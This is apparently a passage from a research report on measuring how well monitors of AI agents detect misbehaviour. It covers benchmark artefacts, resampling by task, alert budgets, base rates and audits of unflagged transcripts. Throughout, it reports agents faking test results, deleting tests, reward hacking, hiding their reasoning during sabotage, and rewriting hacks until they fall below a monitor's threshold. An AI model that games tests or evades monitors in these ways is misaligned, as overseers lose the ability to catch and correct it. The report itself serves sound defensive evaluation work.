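Even when every label in a test set is correct, a monitor can score well without recognising misbehaviour. The bad transcripts may share something else, such as the kind of task they came from, and the monitor may respond to that instead. A feature of a test set that allows this is called a *benchmark artefact*.

Suppose a company tests a monitor on 200 transcripts. Setting A consists of security exercises and setting B of routine maintenance.

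| | Bad | Harmless | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 80 | 20 | 0.9 for every transcript |
| Setting B | 20 | 80 | 0.1 for every transcript |

This monitor only distinguishes security exercises from maintenance. To calculate its AUC, the company compares each of the 100 bad transcripts with each of the 100 harmless ones, making 10,000 pairs, and counts a tie as half a win.

| Bad transcript from | Harmless transcript from | Pairs | Result for the bad transcript |
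|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6,400 | Higher score |
| A | A | 1,600 | Tie |
| B | B | 1,600 | Tie |
| B | A | 400 | Lower score |

AUC = (6,400 + 0.5 × 3,200) / 10,000 = 0.80

Within either setting, every pair of transcripts is tied, so the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing. A developer who saw only the 0.80 would think the monitor was fairly good, but the monitor could not help a reviewer choose between two transcripts from the same setting.

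### Comparing frames from the same video

Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, looked for this problem in UCF-Crime, the collection of crime videos on which many detectors compete. They kept each detector's scores fixed and changed only which frames they compared:

pooled AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻)

per-category AUC = (sum of AUC(c) over every category c) / number of categories

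within-video AUC = (sum of AUC(v) over every video v) / number of videos

Here s⁺ is the score of a random anomalous frame and s⁻ the score of a random normal frame, each from any video in the test set. AUC(c) compares anomalous and normal frames from videos of one type of crime, and AUC(v) compares frames from a single video. The average of AUC(v) includes only videos that contain both kinds of frame. Nearly all published results use pooled AUC.

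These are the results for five of the 16 detectors they compared. The last column uses labels that combine the judgements of several annotators.

| Detector | Pooled | Per-category | Within-video | Within-video, several annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.868 | 0.826 |
| DSANet | 0.894 | 0.757 | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| TrCLIP-VAD | 0.886 | 0.720 | 0.734 | 0.754 |
| π-VAD | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.770 |
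| VadCLIP | 0.878 | 0.703 | 0.676 | 0.748 |

All five detectors did worse when they had to distinguish the crime from other footage by the same camera. DSANet fell from second of the five on pooled AUC to fourth within videos, where it scored 0.08 below π-VAD. GS-MoE led on every measure, so a detector with a high pooled AUC can still be good at finding the event.

Part of the drop comes from ambiguous labels rather than from reliance on the setting. Within one video, many of the normal frames come just before or after the crime, and people disagree about when a crime ends. With the combined labels, π-VAD's lead over DSANet shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.01, which means that one set of labels produced much of the reversal in their ranking.

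For agents, a task is the equivalent of a video. A developer can calculate the AUC within each task that has both bad and harmless runs, then average the results. Each task's figure may be rough, since two bad runs and three harmless ones give only six pairs. The average can still show whether the monitor does more than recognise the task.

The within-task AUC can't replace the pooled one, because it doesn't show whether a given score means the same thing in every setting. Suppose a better monitor gives bad runs 0.8 and harmless runs 0.6 in setting A, but 0.3 and 0.1 in setting B. Its AUC is 1.00 within each setting and 0.96 when pooled. But with a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every harmless run in A and miss every bad run in B. Abdulaziz and Bondarev likewise treat within-video AUC as a measure of locating when an event happens, not of overall detection.

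### How large a difference has to be

The pooled scores in the table are close, so a different selection of test videos might have ranked the detectors differently. To check this, Abdulaziz and Bondarev resampled the 290 test videos 1,000 times. Each time, they drew 290 videos at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and calculated the difference in AUC between two detectors on that draw. They counted the pair as resolved if the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero.

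Most of these detectors start from the output of a general video model trained by others. New detectors are usually presented as improvements on earlier ones that use the same video model, so comparisons between detectors that share a model matter most.

| Video model | Pairs of detectors | Resolved by pooled AUC | Resolved by within-video AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| I3D | 21 | 9 | 13 |
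| CLIP | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the I3D family, pooled AUC resolved nine pairs, all of which include either GS-MoE, the best detector, or BN-WVAD, the worst. It could not separate the other five detectors from one another. It also did not resolve any pair in the same family that differed by 0.004 to 0.005, although recent papers have claimed improvements of that size. Within-video AUC resolved more pairs, largely because the detectors differ more on it. In the VideoMAEv2 family, the best and worst detectors differed by 0.074 on within-video AUC but only 0.018 on pooled AUC.

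The researchers resampled whole videos because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and treating them as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are. Runs of the same agent task also resemble one another, so a developer should resample tasks, keeping all the runs of each together.

Suppose a developer tests two monitors on ten tasks with 20 runs each. The new monitor's AUC is 0.20 higher than the old one's on one task and equal on the other nine, so its average lead is 0.02. To compute a 95% confidence interval for that lead, the developer repeatedly draws ten tasks with replacement. The chance that a draw leaves out the one task where the monitors differ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and in those draws the lead is zero. The interval therefore includes zero, so the developer can't conclude from these 200 transcripts that the new monitor is better.

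Running the monitor more often on the same transcripts would not reduce the uncertainty in its results much. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which reports 95% intervals from resampling, found that a monitor's scores varied little between runs on the same transcript, compared with the uncertainty from the choice of transcripts. Any money left over is better spent on new tasks.

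### When the settings swap labels

Liu and colleagues, who relabelled UCF-Crime and two other video datasets, also tested what happens when a familiar scene gets the opposite label. They split ShanghaiTech, a dataset with normal and anomalous videos of 13 scenes, so that each scene in the training set had only normal or only anomalous videos.

| | Scenes with normal videos | Scenes with anomalous videos | AUC | False alarm rate |
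|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–6 | 7–10 | – | – |
| Easy test | 11–13 | 11–13 | 0.946 | 0.4% |
| Hard test | 7–10 | 1–6 | 0.164 | 44.1% |

The easy test resembles the usual benchmarks, because its scenes are new to the detector. On the hard test, the detector did much worse than guessing. Its AUC was 0.164, which means it ranked the normal frame above the anomalous one in about 84% of pairs. It had evidently learned which scenes were bad. It had probably also learned something about anomalies, because it did well in the three new scenes, but the scene affected its scores more when the two kinds of evidence conflicted.

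Real training sets rarely separate scenes as completely as this one. To find out whether detectors trained on larger collections have the same weakness, Liu and colleagues made "hard normal" videos, in which nothing bad happens in a place where the detector has seen something bad. They took still images from anomalous training videos and had a video generator continue each one harmlessly. In one example, a cleaner walks around where the original video showed an explosion. These are some of the false alarm rates at a threshold of 0.5:

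| Detector | Original UCF-Crime test | Hard normal videos |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100% |
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% |
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% |
| UR-DMU, trained on labels that mark when the anomaly occurs | 0.5% | 13.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to scene overfitting, but the detectors might also have reacted to something odd in the generated footage. Generating harmless videos from scenes that were normal in training would help separate these explanations, because a detector that reacts to generated footage in itself should flag those videos too.

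Developers can make hard normal examples more easily for agents, because they can rerun the same task. The best counterpart to a bad run is a harmless run with the same instructions, tools and files. If an agent faked its test results while repairing the price-rounding function, the developer can collect runs in which it repaired the function honestly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) did this on a larger scale for hijacked agents. It combined each attack with every user task it generated, producing 2,081 runs with a successful attack and 3,299 harmless runs on shared tasks.

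*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses even closer matches. The researchers simulated agents that carry out harmful requests, then cut each transcript just before the agent acted and had it refuse instead. The two transcripts are identical up to that point, so a monitor can tell them apart only by what the agent does next. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful runs from the earliest refusals with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91. But most of the underlying models still flagged 28% to 48% of those refusals, at settings meant to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. A monitor that judged the conversation as a whole usually scored the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 on a ten-point suspicion scale.

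Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the definition of suspicious behaviour. A company watching for users with bad intentions might want to see the refused requests. If the monitor is supposed to judge the agent, the flags are mistakes, because it is reacting to an alarming topic rather than to what the agent did. Tools that look for hidden instructions in text have the same problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test for it called NotInject, which consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

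### Testing on harmless runs alone

A developer can look for this kind of bias without any examples of misbehaviour. Abdulaziz and Bondarev labelled the videos in UCF-Crime by twelve properties, including whether the picture was in colour, how sharp it was and how crowded the scene was. They then compared the detectors' average scores on normal footage only:

b = P(score with the property > score without it) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

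b is an AUC calculated with the property as the label instead of the anomaly. Since all the footage is normal, a detector that ignores the property should have a b of about 0.5.

Recording quality affected every detector's suspicion scores. Sharp videos outscored blurry ones in 56% to 71% of pairs. Colour videos outscored greyscale ones in only 17% to 47%, so normal greyscale footage, often infrared video shot at night, tended to look more suspicious. A minimal detector showed similar biases when the researchers trained it on the same video models, which suggests that much of the bias comes from those models. Field of view was the only recording property that had no noticeable effect on any detector.

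These biases inflated the pooled AUC only slightly. When the researchers compared anomalous frames only with normal frames that shared a property, the AUC typically changed by 0.004. Most of the properties probably shifted the scores of normal and anomalous frames alike, so their effects largely cancelled out. Colour had a larger effect, accounting for 0.027 of AUC on average and 0.069 for one detector. The twelve properties therefore explain only a small part of the gap between pooled and within-video AUC. Differences in camera and location, which remain even between two sharp colour videos, may explain some of the rest.

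The bias still affects the people who review alerts, because a single threshold will produce more false alarms from the greyscale cameras. A company can run the same test on harmless agent transcripts, grouped by length, programming language, the model that produced them or whether they mention passwords. If long harmless runs score higher than short ones in 80% of pairs, reviewers will spend much of their time on long harmless runs, regardless of the AUC.

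Some of these responses may be reasonable. An agent that handles passwords can do more damage than one that formats text, so a cautious monitor might score it higher. The test shows which properties the monitor responds to, and the developer has to decide which of them belong in the definition of suspicious behaviour.

### Keeping tasks apart in training and testing

A monitor trained on labelled transcripts can also learn the setting from tasks that appear in both its training and test data. Developers usually split their transcripts at random, which puts runs of the same task in both sets. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much this raises the test score.

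The study used RAS-Eval, a collection of 605 harmless runs and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with the inputs or outputs of the agent's tools, covering 80 tasks. Zavrak trained a detector once with the runs split randomly between training and testing, and once with different tasks in each. One version of the detector read only metadata, meaning the tool names, the length of each response and a number calculated from each input. The other read the text of the inputs and responses.

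| What the detector read | AUC, random division | AUC, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Metadata seemed to identify attacks quite well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks it was only slightly better than guessing. Zavrak concludes that the detector had memorised which tools go with which task. Reading the text remained useful on new tasks, though less so than its almost perfect results suggested when the data was split at random.

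Even the 0.891 may be too high, because all the attacks targeted a single model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless runs came from eight models. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify glm-4-flash among the harmless runs. But the text might identify it if the model has a recognisable style, and the detector could then score well partly by recognising the model. There were too few harmless runs by glm-4-flash to repeat the test on that model alone.

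Holding out tasks does not remove artefacts that all the tasks in a dataset share. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) held out whole datasets instead. Fomin trained detectors of malicious prompts on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets, six of which contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 on prompts from a dataset the detector had never seen. With a smaller model, the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

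A second classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Where a dataset contains only one kind of prompt, recognising the dataset is enough to label the prompt correctly. But the first classifier's accuracy also fell on a dataset that was half malicious, from 94.5% to 69.1% when that dataset was held out of training. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the data and removing the signals that identified each dataset, and none closed the gap.

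A language model that only follows written monitoring instructions has not been trained on the company's test set, so it should be less prone to memorising it. The arithmetic of the two-setting example still applies, because the model can easily treat everything that looks like a security exercise as suspicious. People also revise monitoring instructions after seeing what the monitor got wrong. If they revise them on the test tasks, the score will be too high for much the same reason as in Zavrak's study. The developer should set aside some tasks that nobody looks at while writing the instructions.

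A developer may not know which examples another company's monitor was trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) addresses this by directly measuring how much the training and test data of published detectors overlap.

### Removing the traces of staging

Staging misbehaviour can introduce artefacts that reveal which runs were staged. METR edited the honest runs in the same way as the staged ones, which helps prevent a monitor from telling them apart by signs of editing. The runs can still differ in other ways, for example if all the bad ones come from one model or involve the same kind of misbehaviour.

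*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in a published set of attacks on chatbots all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of text added to the end to defeat the model's safeguards. A detector could have caught them all by recognising that one request. The researchers built a new set of 850 different requests with the same kind of ending, and also tested the requests without the ending. If a detector responds to the harmful request rather than only to the ending, it should still flag the request when the ending is removed.

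A developer can adapt this test to agents by cutting off a run just before the misbehaviour. If the agent fakes its test results at step 60, the monitor receives only the first 59 steps. The monitor also receives honest runs of the same task, cut at similar points. If it can still separate the two groups, it is using something other than the faked results. That might be a trace of staging or a genuine warning sign, such as the agent writing down its plan. A person has to read some of the highest-scoring openings to find out which.

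### Whether the flag comes in time

AUC does not measure when a monitor raises the alarm. Liu and colleagues showed this by rearranging VadCLIP's scores within each anomalous event. They put the highest scores first to simulate early detection and last to simulate late detection. The AUC was 0.900 every time because the set of scores had not changed.

Their alternative is *latency-aware average precision*, or LaAP. It replaces recall with a measure that gives each detection credit according to how far into the event it comes:

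s(Δ) = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (2Δ − 1)))

Δ is 0 at the start of the event and 1 at the end. A detection a quarter of the way through gets 0.97, one in the middle gets 0.50, and one three-quarters of the way through gets 0.03. Later detections of the same event also count for less. VadCLIP's LaAP was 0.740 with the original scores, 0.783 with the early version and 0.675 with the late one. MGFN had one of the lower AUCs on UCF-Crime but the highest LaAP of the detectors trained without exact timings.

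When a monitor can stop the agent, the timing of its flags matters in a way that it doesn't for an offline monitor. Pramod and colleagues give such a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In their example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, then collects the passwords that come back and sends them to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent the theft. They also count a flag at message 1 as a failure, because nothing harmful has happened yet and the interruption would disrupt ordinary work.

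They tested monitors on attacks in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. These are the results for monitors that used the model Gemma 4 and flagged at most 10% of harmless runs:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
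| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another step has selected from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Calling these failures may be too strict. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, only one came before anything harmful appeared in the transcript, and many companies would rather hear about a developing attack too soon than too late. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points in the monitors they checked. The start of the window is also uncertain. Language models chose it, and two of them picked the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts they both labelled.

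### Whether the flag points to the right place

A monitor can also flag the right transcript for the wrong reason. *Street Scene* (Ramachandra and Jones, 2019), which introduced the single-street footage on which general detectors later failed, describes the same problem in video. The usual test counts a frame as a correct detection if it contains an anomaly and the detector flags any part of it. In one frame, a person opens a car boot in the top left corner while the detector flags a different part of the street. The test counts this as a success, although the detector missed the anomaly and raised a false alarm.

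An older remedy required the detector to flag at least 40% of the anomalous pixels. Ramachandra and Jones point out that a detector can get around this by marking the whole frame whenever it flags anything. That covers every anomaly, and on a normal frame it still counts as only one false alarm. They propose comparing regions instead:

overlap = area in both the flagged and the true region / area in either region

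An anomalous region counts as detected if its overlap with a flagged region is at least 0.1, a low threshold that allows for imprecise labels. A flagged region that overlaps no anomalous region by that much counts as a false alarm, even if the frame contains an anomaly elsewhere. Under the usual test, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal frames scored about as well as one of the researchers' own methods, but it did poorly when they checked whether it flagged the right regions.

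For an agent, the regions can be ranges of steps. Suppose the misbehaviour runs from step 40 to step 49 of a 300-step transcript, and the monitor marks steps 45 to 54. Five steps are in both ranges and 15 are in at least one, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, and the detection counts. If the monitor marked all 300 steps, the overlap would be 10/300, or 0.03, and the detection would not count.

Ramachandra and Jones also count events separately from frames, because a person who loiters for a long time fills many frames and would otherwise dominate the score. One of their two methods found more of the anomalous regions, while the other found more events when false alarms were few. The choice of what to count could matter even more for agents. If a test set contains one incident of 200 steps and ten incidents of two steps each, a monitor that finds only the long one catches 91% of the bad steps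 but only one of the 11 incidents.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) applies this idea to agents that do machine-learning research. Its monitors have to name the specific commands an agent used to cheat. Scoring only a verdict on the transcript would be easier, but it would credit a monitor that flagged the rounding agent for running its tests forty times and missed the test the agent had deleted. A reviewer who received that alert would find nothing wrong with the repeated tests and might well clear the run.

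## Setting the alert threshold and estimating what is missed

A company that has tested its monitor still has to decide how high a transcript must score to become an alert. Suppose its agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, 50 of which show misbehaviour. A monitor with 80% recall flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. The number of alerts reviewers have to read then depends mostly on the false positive rate.

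| False positive rate | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 40 | About 1,040 | 4% |
| 0.06% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |

These rows describe two different monitors. The company can't turn the first into the second by raising its threshold, because a higher threshold would also miss some of the 40 real cases.

### Why most alerts are false

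Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the *base rate*, b, which is the share of all transcripts that are bad:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

Here b is 0.0005. Harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising the first monitor's recall to 100%, so that it caught all 50 bad transcripts, would raise its precision only from 3.8% to 4.8%.

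People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge how good a detector is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how it affects software that detects break-ins to computer networks. In his example, a small network logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions with the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%.

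Axelsson then groups the records into 100,000 events a day, the same as the number of transcripts in the example above. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. At that point, he writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

Axelsson's evidence on how people respond to false alarms is weaker than his arithmetic. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, even the monitor with 40% precision raises too many false alarms. It would need a false positive rate of 0.04% for half its alerts to be real. Researchers whose job is to read transcripts may tolerate more false alarms than Axelsson's security officer,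 who has other duties.

The base rate also explains most of the harmlessness of unflagged transcripts. With the better monitor, 99.99% of them are harmless, but 99.95% of the company's transcripts would be harmless without any monitor. The 99.99% figure is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor works.

### Fitting the alerts to the reviewers

In practice, the number of alerts that people can read often decides the threshold. This number is the company's *alert budget*. Suppose the first monitor, the one with 1,040 alerts, gives these results at three thresholds:

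| Threshold | Alerts | Real cases flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Medium | 400 | 32 | 8% | 64% |
| Low | 1,040 | 40 | 4% | 80% |

Going from the high threshold to the medium one adds 300 alerts and 12 real cases, so reviewers read 25 extra transcripts for each additional case they find. Going from medium to low requires 80 extra transcripts per additional case. The company can measure this extra work by reading the alerts, without knowing how many cases the monitor misses, and stop lowering the threshold when finding another case takes more work than it is worth. The stopping point should differ between kinds of misbehaviour, because 80 transcripts is little to read for a backdoor but a lot for an unnecessary file.

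A small alert budget limits recall when misbehaviour is common. If 2% of the transcripts were bad, roughly the rate of severe misrepresentation found in the study of real coding sessions, there would be 2,000 bad transcripts a day. A perfect monitor with a budget of 100 alerts would catch 5% of them. For behaviour this common, it makes more sense to estimate how often it happens than to investigate every case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, in which language models grade large numbers of transcripts to produce overall statistics and people inspect a smaller sample.

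Another way to meet the budget is to add a second automated stage, as Anthropic does. The first monitor could send its 1,040 alerts to a filter that passes on only 100. If the filter keeps all 40 real cases, reviewers get the same alerts as they would from the better monitor. If it discards 10 of those cases, recall falls to 60%, even though the first stage flags 80% of real cases.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) addresses the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding. A reviewer of agents could likewise wait to act on a weak alert until the same agent triggers another, but the agent could continue in the meantime.

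### Calibrating to a fixed alert rate

UK AISI's control team starts from the budget when it calibrates its misalignment classifier. It fixes the *alert rate*, the share of all transcripts that the classifier flags. This is easier to measure than the false positive rate because it requires no labels. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score a sample of ordinary transcripts and choose the threshold that flags about 0.1% of them.
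2. Read the flagged transcripts and calculate precision.
3. Apply the same threshold to a collection of known misbehaviour, drawn from the three sources described earlier, and use the share it flags as an approximation of recall.

In the running example, an alert rate of 0.1% means 100 alerts a day. If 40 of one day's alerts are bad, that day's precision is exactly 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for long-run precision is about 31% to 50%.

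The team had no live transcripts to calibrate on, so it assembled 2,997 transcripts to stand in for ordinary use: 2,000 conversations between people and chatbots, 971 agent runs without misbehaviour, and 26 examples of reward hacking from METR's MALT dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet rated each transcript from 1 to 100 for how likely it was to show an intentional violation of the developer's specification.

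At the 0.1% setting, the classifier flagged three transcripts. The team judged two to be real, both examples of reward hacking from METR, and one to be ambiguous because, during a test of dangerous capabilities, the agent had written code with both harmless and harmful uses. The ratings were whole numbers and many transcripts shared the same one, so moving the threshold by one point could change the alert rate considerably. A larger sample would not fix this.

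Recall on the assembled examples ranged from 0% to 85%. It was very low when an agent disguised its reasoning or said little about its plan while sabotaging research on how models work internally. The team considers that setting low-stakes, so it was more surprised by the low recall on sabotage of an AI lab's code and infrastructure, where the stakes are high. The team had done little to improve the classifier's instructions and presents the results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

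The 7% recall on METR's natural reward hacking is weaker evidence of a poor classifier than it seems. The calibration set contained 26 such examples, but an alert rate of 0.1% allowed only three alerts, so even a perfect classifier could have flagged at most 12% of the examples. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier recognises reward hacking should therefore also report its recall at a higher alert rate, or its AUC.

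The selection bias the team warns of in natural examples can inflate measured recall. Suppose 40 of the day's 50 bad transcripts are obvious and 10 are subtle. The monitor catches 38 of the obvious ones and 2 of the subtle ones, so its real recall is 80%. If 95% of the company's collected examples are obvious, its measured recall will be about 91%. Adding the monitor's own past alerts to the collection inflates the figure further, because at an unchanged threshold the monitor would catch practically all of them again.

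Recall on known examples may also fall if an agent adapts to the monitor. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitor Anthropic uses during training reliably caught around 90% of known reward hacks in a test. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the detected hacks repeatedly, showing it the monitor's reasoning after each attempt. About 40% of these hacks ended up below the alert threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train models against this monitor.

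### What a random check can prove

The obvious way to estimate misses is to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The better monitor leaves 99,900 unflagged, and 10 of those are bad. Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the 99,900 and find nothing wrong.

Each missed case has a chance of about 1 − s of staying out of the sample, where s is the share that reviewers read. The chance that every missed case stays out is therefore about:

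(1 − sampled share)^misses

To find the largest number of misses that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

sampled share = 3,000 / 99,900 ≈ 0.03

0.97^misses = 0.05

misses = ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 ≈ 98

The company can therefore rule out only totals above about 98 misses. With 40 real cases flagged and 98 missed, recall would be 40/138, or 29%. The monitor's real recall is 80%, but the company cannot tell from the sample whether the monitor catches most of the misbehaviour or misses most of it. With 10 misses among 99,900 transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 will contain no misses about 74% of the time, so the company should expect a clean sample.

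To rule out five or more misses, the company needs a sample so large that five would all stay out of it only 5% of the time:

(1 − sampled share)^5 = 0.05

sampled share = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

That is about 45,000 transcripts, all of which would have to be harmless. This monitor would be very unlikely to pass the test, because with 10 misses, the sample would probably contain four or five of them.

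Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week by hand. At that pace, the sample of 3,000 would take more than a year and the sample of 45,000 about 17 years. Language models can do some of the reading, but they cost money and make mistakes. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Charnock and colleagues, analysing roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000 in AI usage.

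The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only half, a sample of 3,000 is equivalent to about 1,500 transcripts reviewed without error. Finding no bad transcripts in the sample would then be consistent with up to 198 misses and a recall as low as 17%.

Estimates of what the monitor misses improve as daily samples accumulate. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts a day for 15 days, they will have read 45,000 out of about 1.5 million. Over that time the monitor will have flagged 600 real cases and missed 150, and the sample should contain four or five of the misses. If reviewers find five, each represents about 33 transcripts, which gives an estimate of 167 misses and a recall of 78%. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 61% to 92%, which is still wide but much narrower than one day's sample would give,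 provided that the agents, their work and the monitor stayed the same throughout.

### Reading more just below the threshold

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on unflagged transcripts with fairly high scores. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 2,000 transcripts just below the threshold, and the other 2 are among the remaining 97,900. Reviewers can still read 3,000 transcripts, but take 1,000 from the group just below the threshold and 2,000 from the rest.

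| Group | Transcripts | Misses | Share read | Misses that reviewers should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| All lower scores | 97,900 | 2 | 2% | 0.04 |

The reviewers should find about four misses, whereas a simple random sample would usually contain none. They can use the misses to improve the monitor's instructions or to justify a lower threshold.

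Because reviewers read the two groups at different rates, simply adding up the misses would give the wrong total. The company should divide the number found in each group by the share read:

estimated misses = found in upper group / 0.50 + found in lower group / 0.02

If reviewers find four misses in the upper group and none in the lower one, the estimate is 8. If they also find one of the low-scoring misses, the estimate rises by about 50. The estimates average to the correct total over many days, but on any one day they are usually slightly too low and occasionally far too high.

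This method also gives weaker evidence about the transcripts the monitor confidently rated harmless. If all 2,000 transcripts sampled from the lower group are clean, up to about 145 misses could remain in that group. After a clean random sample of 3,000, the upper limit would be 98 across all the unflagged transcripts. The low-scoring misses may be the ones that matter most. A transcript like the one from Mythos 5's attack, with its misleading justifications, could score well below the threshold, so the company should always spend part of its reading time on the lowest scores.

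### Several raters and no answer key

Statistical methods can estimate how often raters are wrong when nobody knows the right answers. They use the pattern of agreement between raters. The raters can be people, monitors or both.

A simple version needs two monitors, with reviewers checking every alert. Suppose the first monitor flagged 40 real cases, and a second monitor reading the same 100,000 transcripts flags 30, including 24 of those 40. The first monitor therefore caught 80% of the second one's cases. If those cases are a fair sample of all the misbehaviour, the first monitor's overall recall is also 80%, so there are about 50 real cases in total. The two monitors together found 46, so both missed about four.

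Hui and Walter, in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), showed how to do without the reviewers. Their method applies two tests to two populations in which the condition is more common in one than in the other. Two monitors could read the transcripts of two teams, for example. Each monitor has an unknown recall, r, and an unknown false positive rate, f, and each team has its own base rate, b. The share of a team's transcripts that both monitors flag should then be:

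b × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂

Similar equations give the shares that only the first monitor flags, only the second flags, or neither flags. These four shares add up to 1, so each team provides three independent figures, and the two teams together provide six. There are also six unknowns (two recalls, two false positive rates and two base rates), so the company can solve for them if it assumes the monitors do better than chance. With three monitors, one team is enough, because there are seven figures and seven unknowns.

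The method assumes that each monitor has the same error rates in both teams. This may not hold for agents, because AlignmentCheck had very different false positive rates on two collections of runs.

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) handles any number of raters and more than two labels. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority verdict on each case, and uses it to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If three reviewers disagree about a transcript, the method might favour the one with the lowest estimated error rates over the other two.

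All these calculations assume that once a transcript's true label is fixed, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Suppose there are 100 bad transcripts a day, 50 of which neither monitor can recognise. The monitors still flag 40 and 30 real cases, with 24 in common, so the calculation still gives 50 bad transcripts and a recall of 80% for the first monitor. Its true recall is 40%, but the counts can't show this because the other 50 cases never appear in them.

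Language models used as monitors are likely to share blind spots, just as language models used as judges are. The same false explanation in a transcript may also mislead several of them. They can also share false alarms. If three monitors all flag security exercises, Dawid and Skene's method may label the exercises as misbehaviour and rate a careful reviewer who clears them as unreliable. Adding more monitors of the same kind would reinforce that result.

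Statisticians can add terms for correlated mistakes, but the company then has to estimate or assume a value for each one. A better approach is to choose raters that use different evidence, such as a monitor that reads the transcript, a program that checks access logs and a detector that uses the agent's activations. Their mistakes may still coincide, but they will have fewer causes in common.

Accuracy is also hard to estimate when misbehaviour is rare. In the example, only 0.05% of transcripts are bad, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in the estimated false positive rate is as large as the base rate. The company will get steadier estimates from a smaller set in which bad transcripts are more common. Those estimates will describe the monitor's accuracy on that set, and the company must choose the set without favouring transcripts that one of the monitors flags.

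### The evidence companies could publish

In a GovAI study of offline monitoring, Jørgensen and Homewood ask companies for evidence about the whole process, from the agent's action to the reviewer's decision. They found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about their offline monitoring, and too little for outsiders to judge how well it works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard flagged transcripts before anyone reads them.

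GovAI wants companies to report how much of their agents' output they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. The losses add up. Suppose a company tracks what happens to 50 bad transcripts:

| Stage | Share that passes | Bad transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 45 |
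| The monitor flags it | 80% | 36 |
| The second filter keeps it | 75% | 27 |
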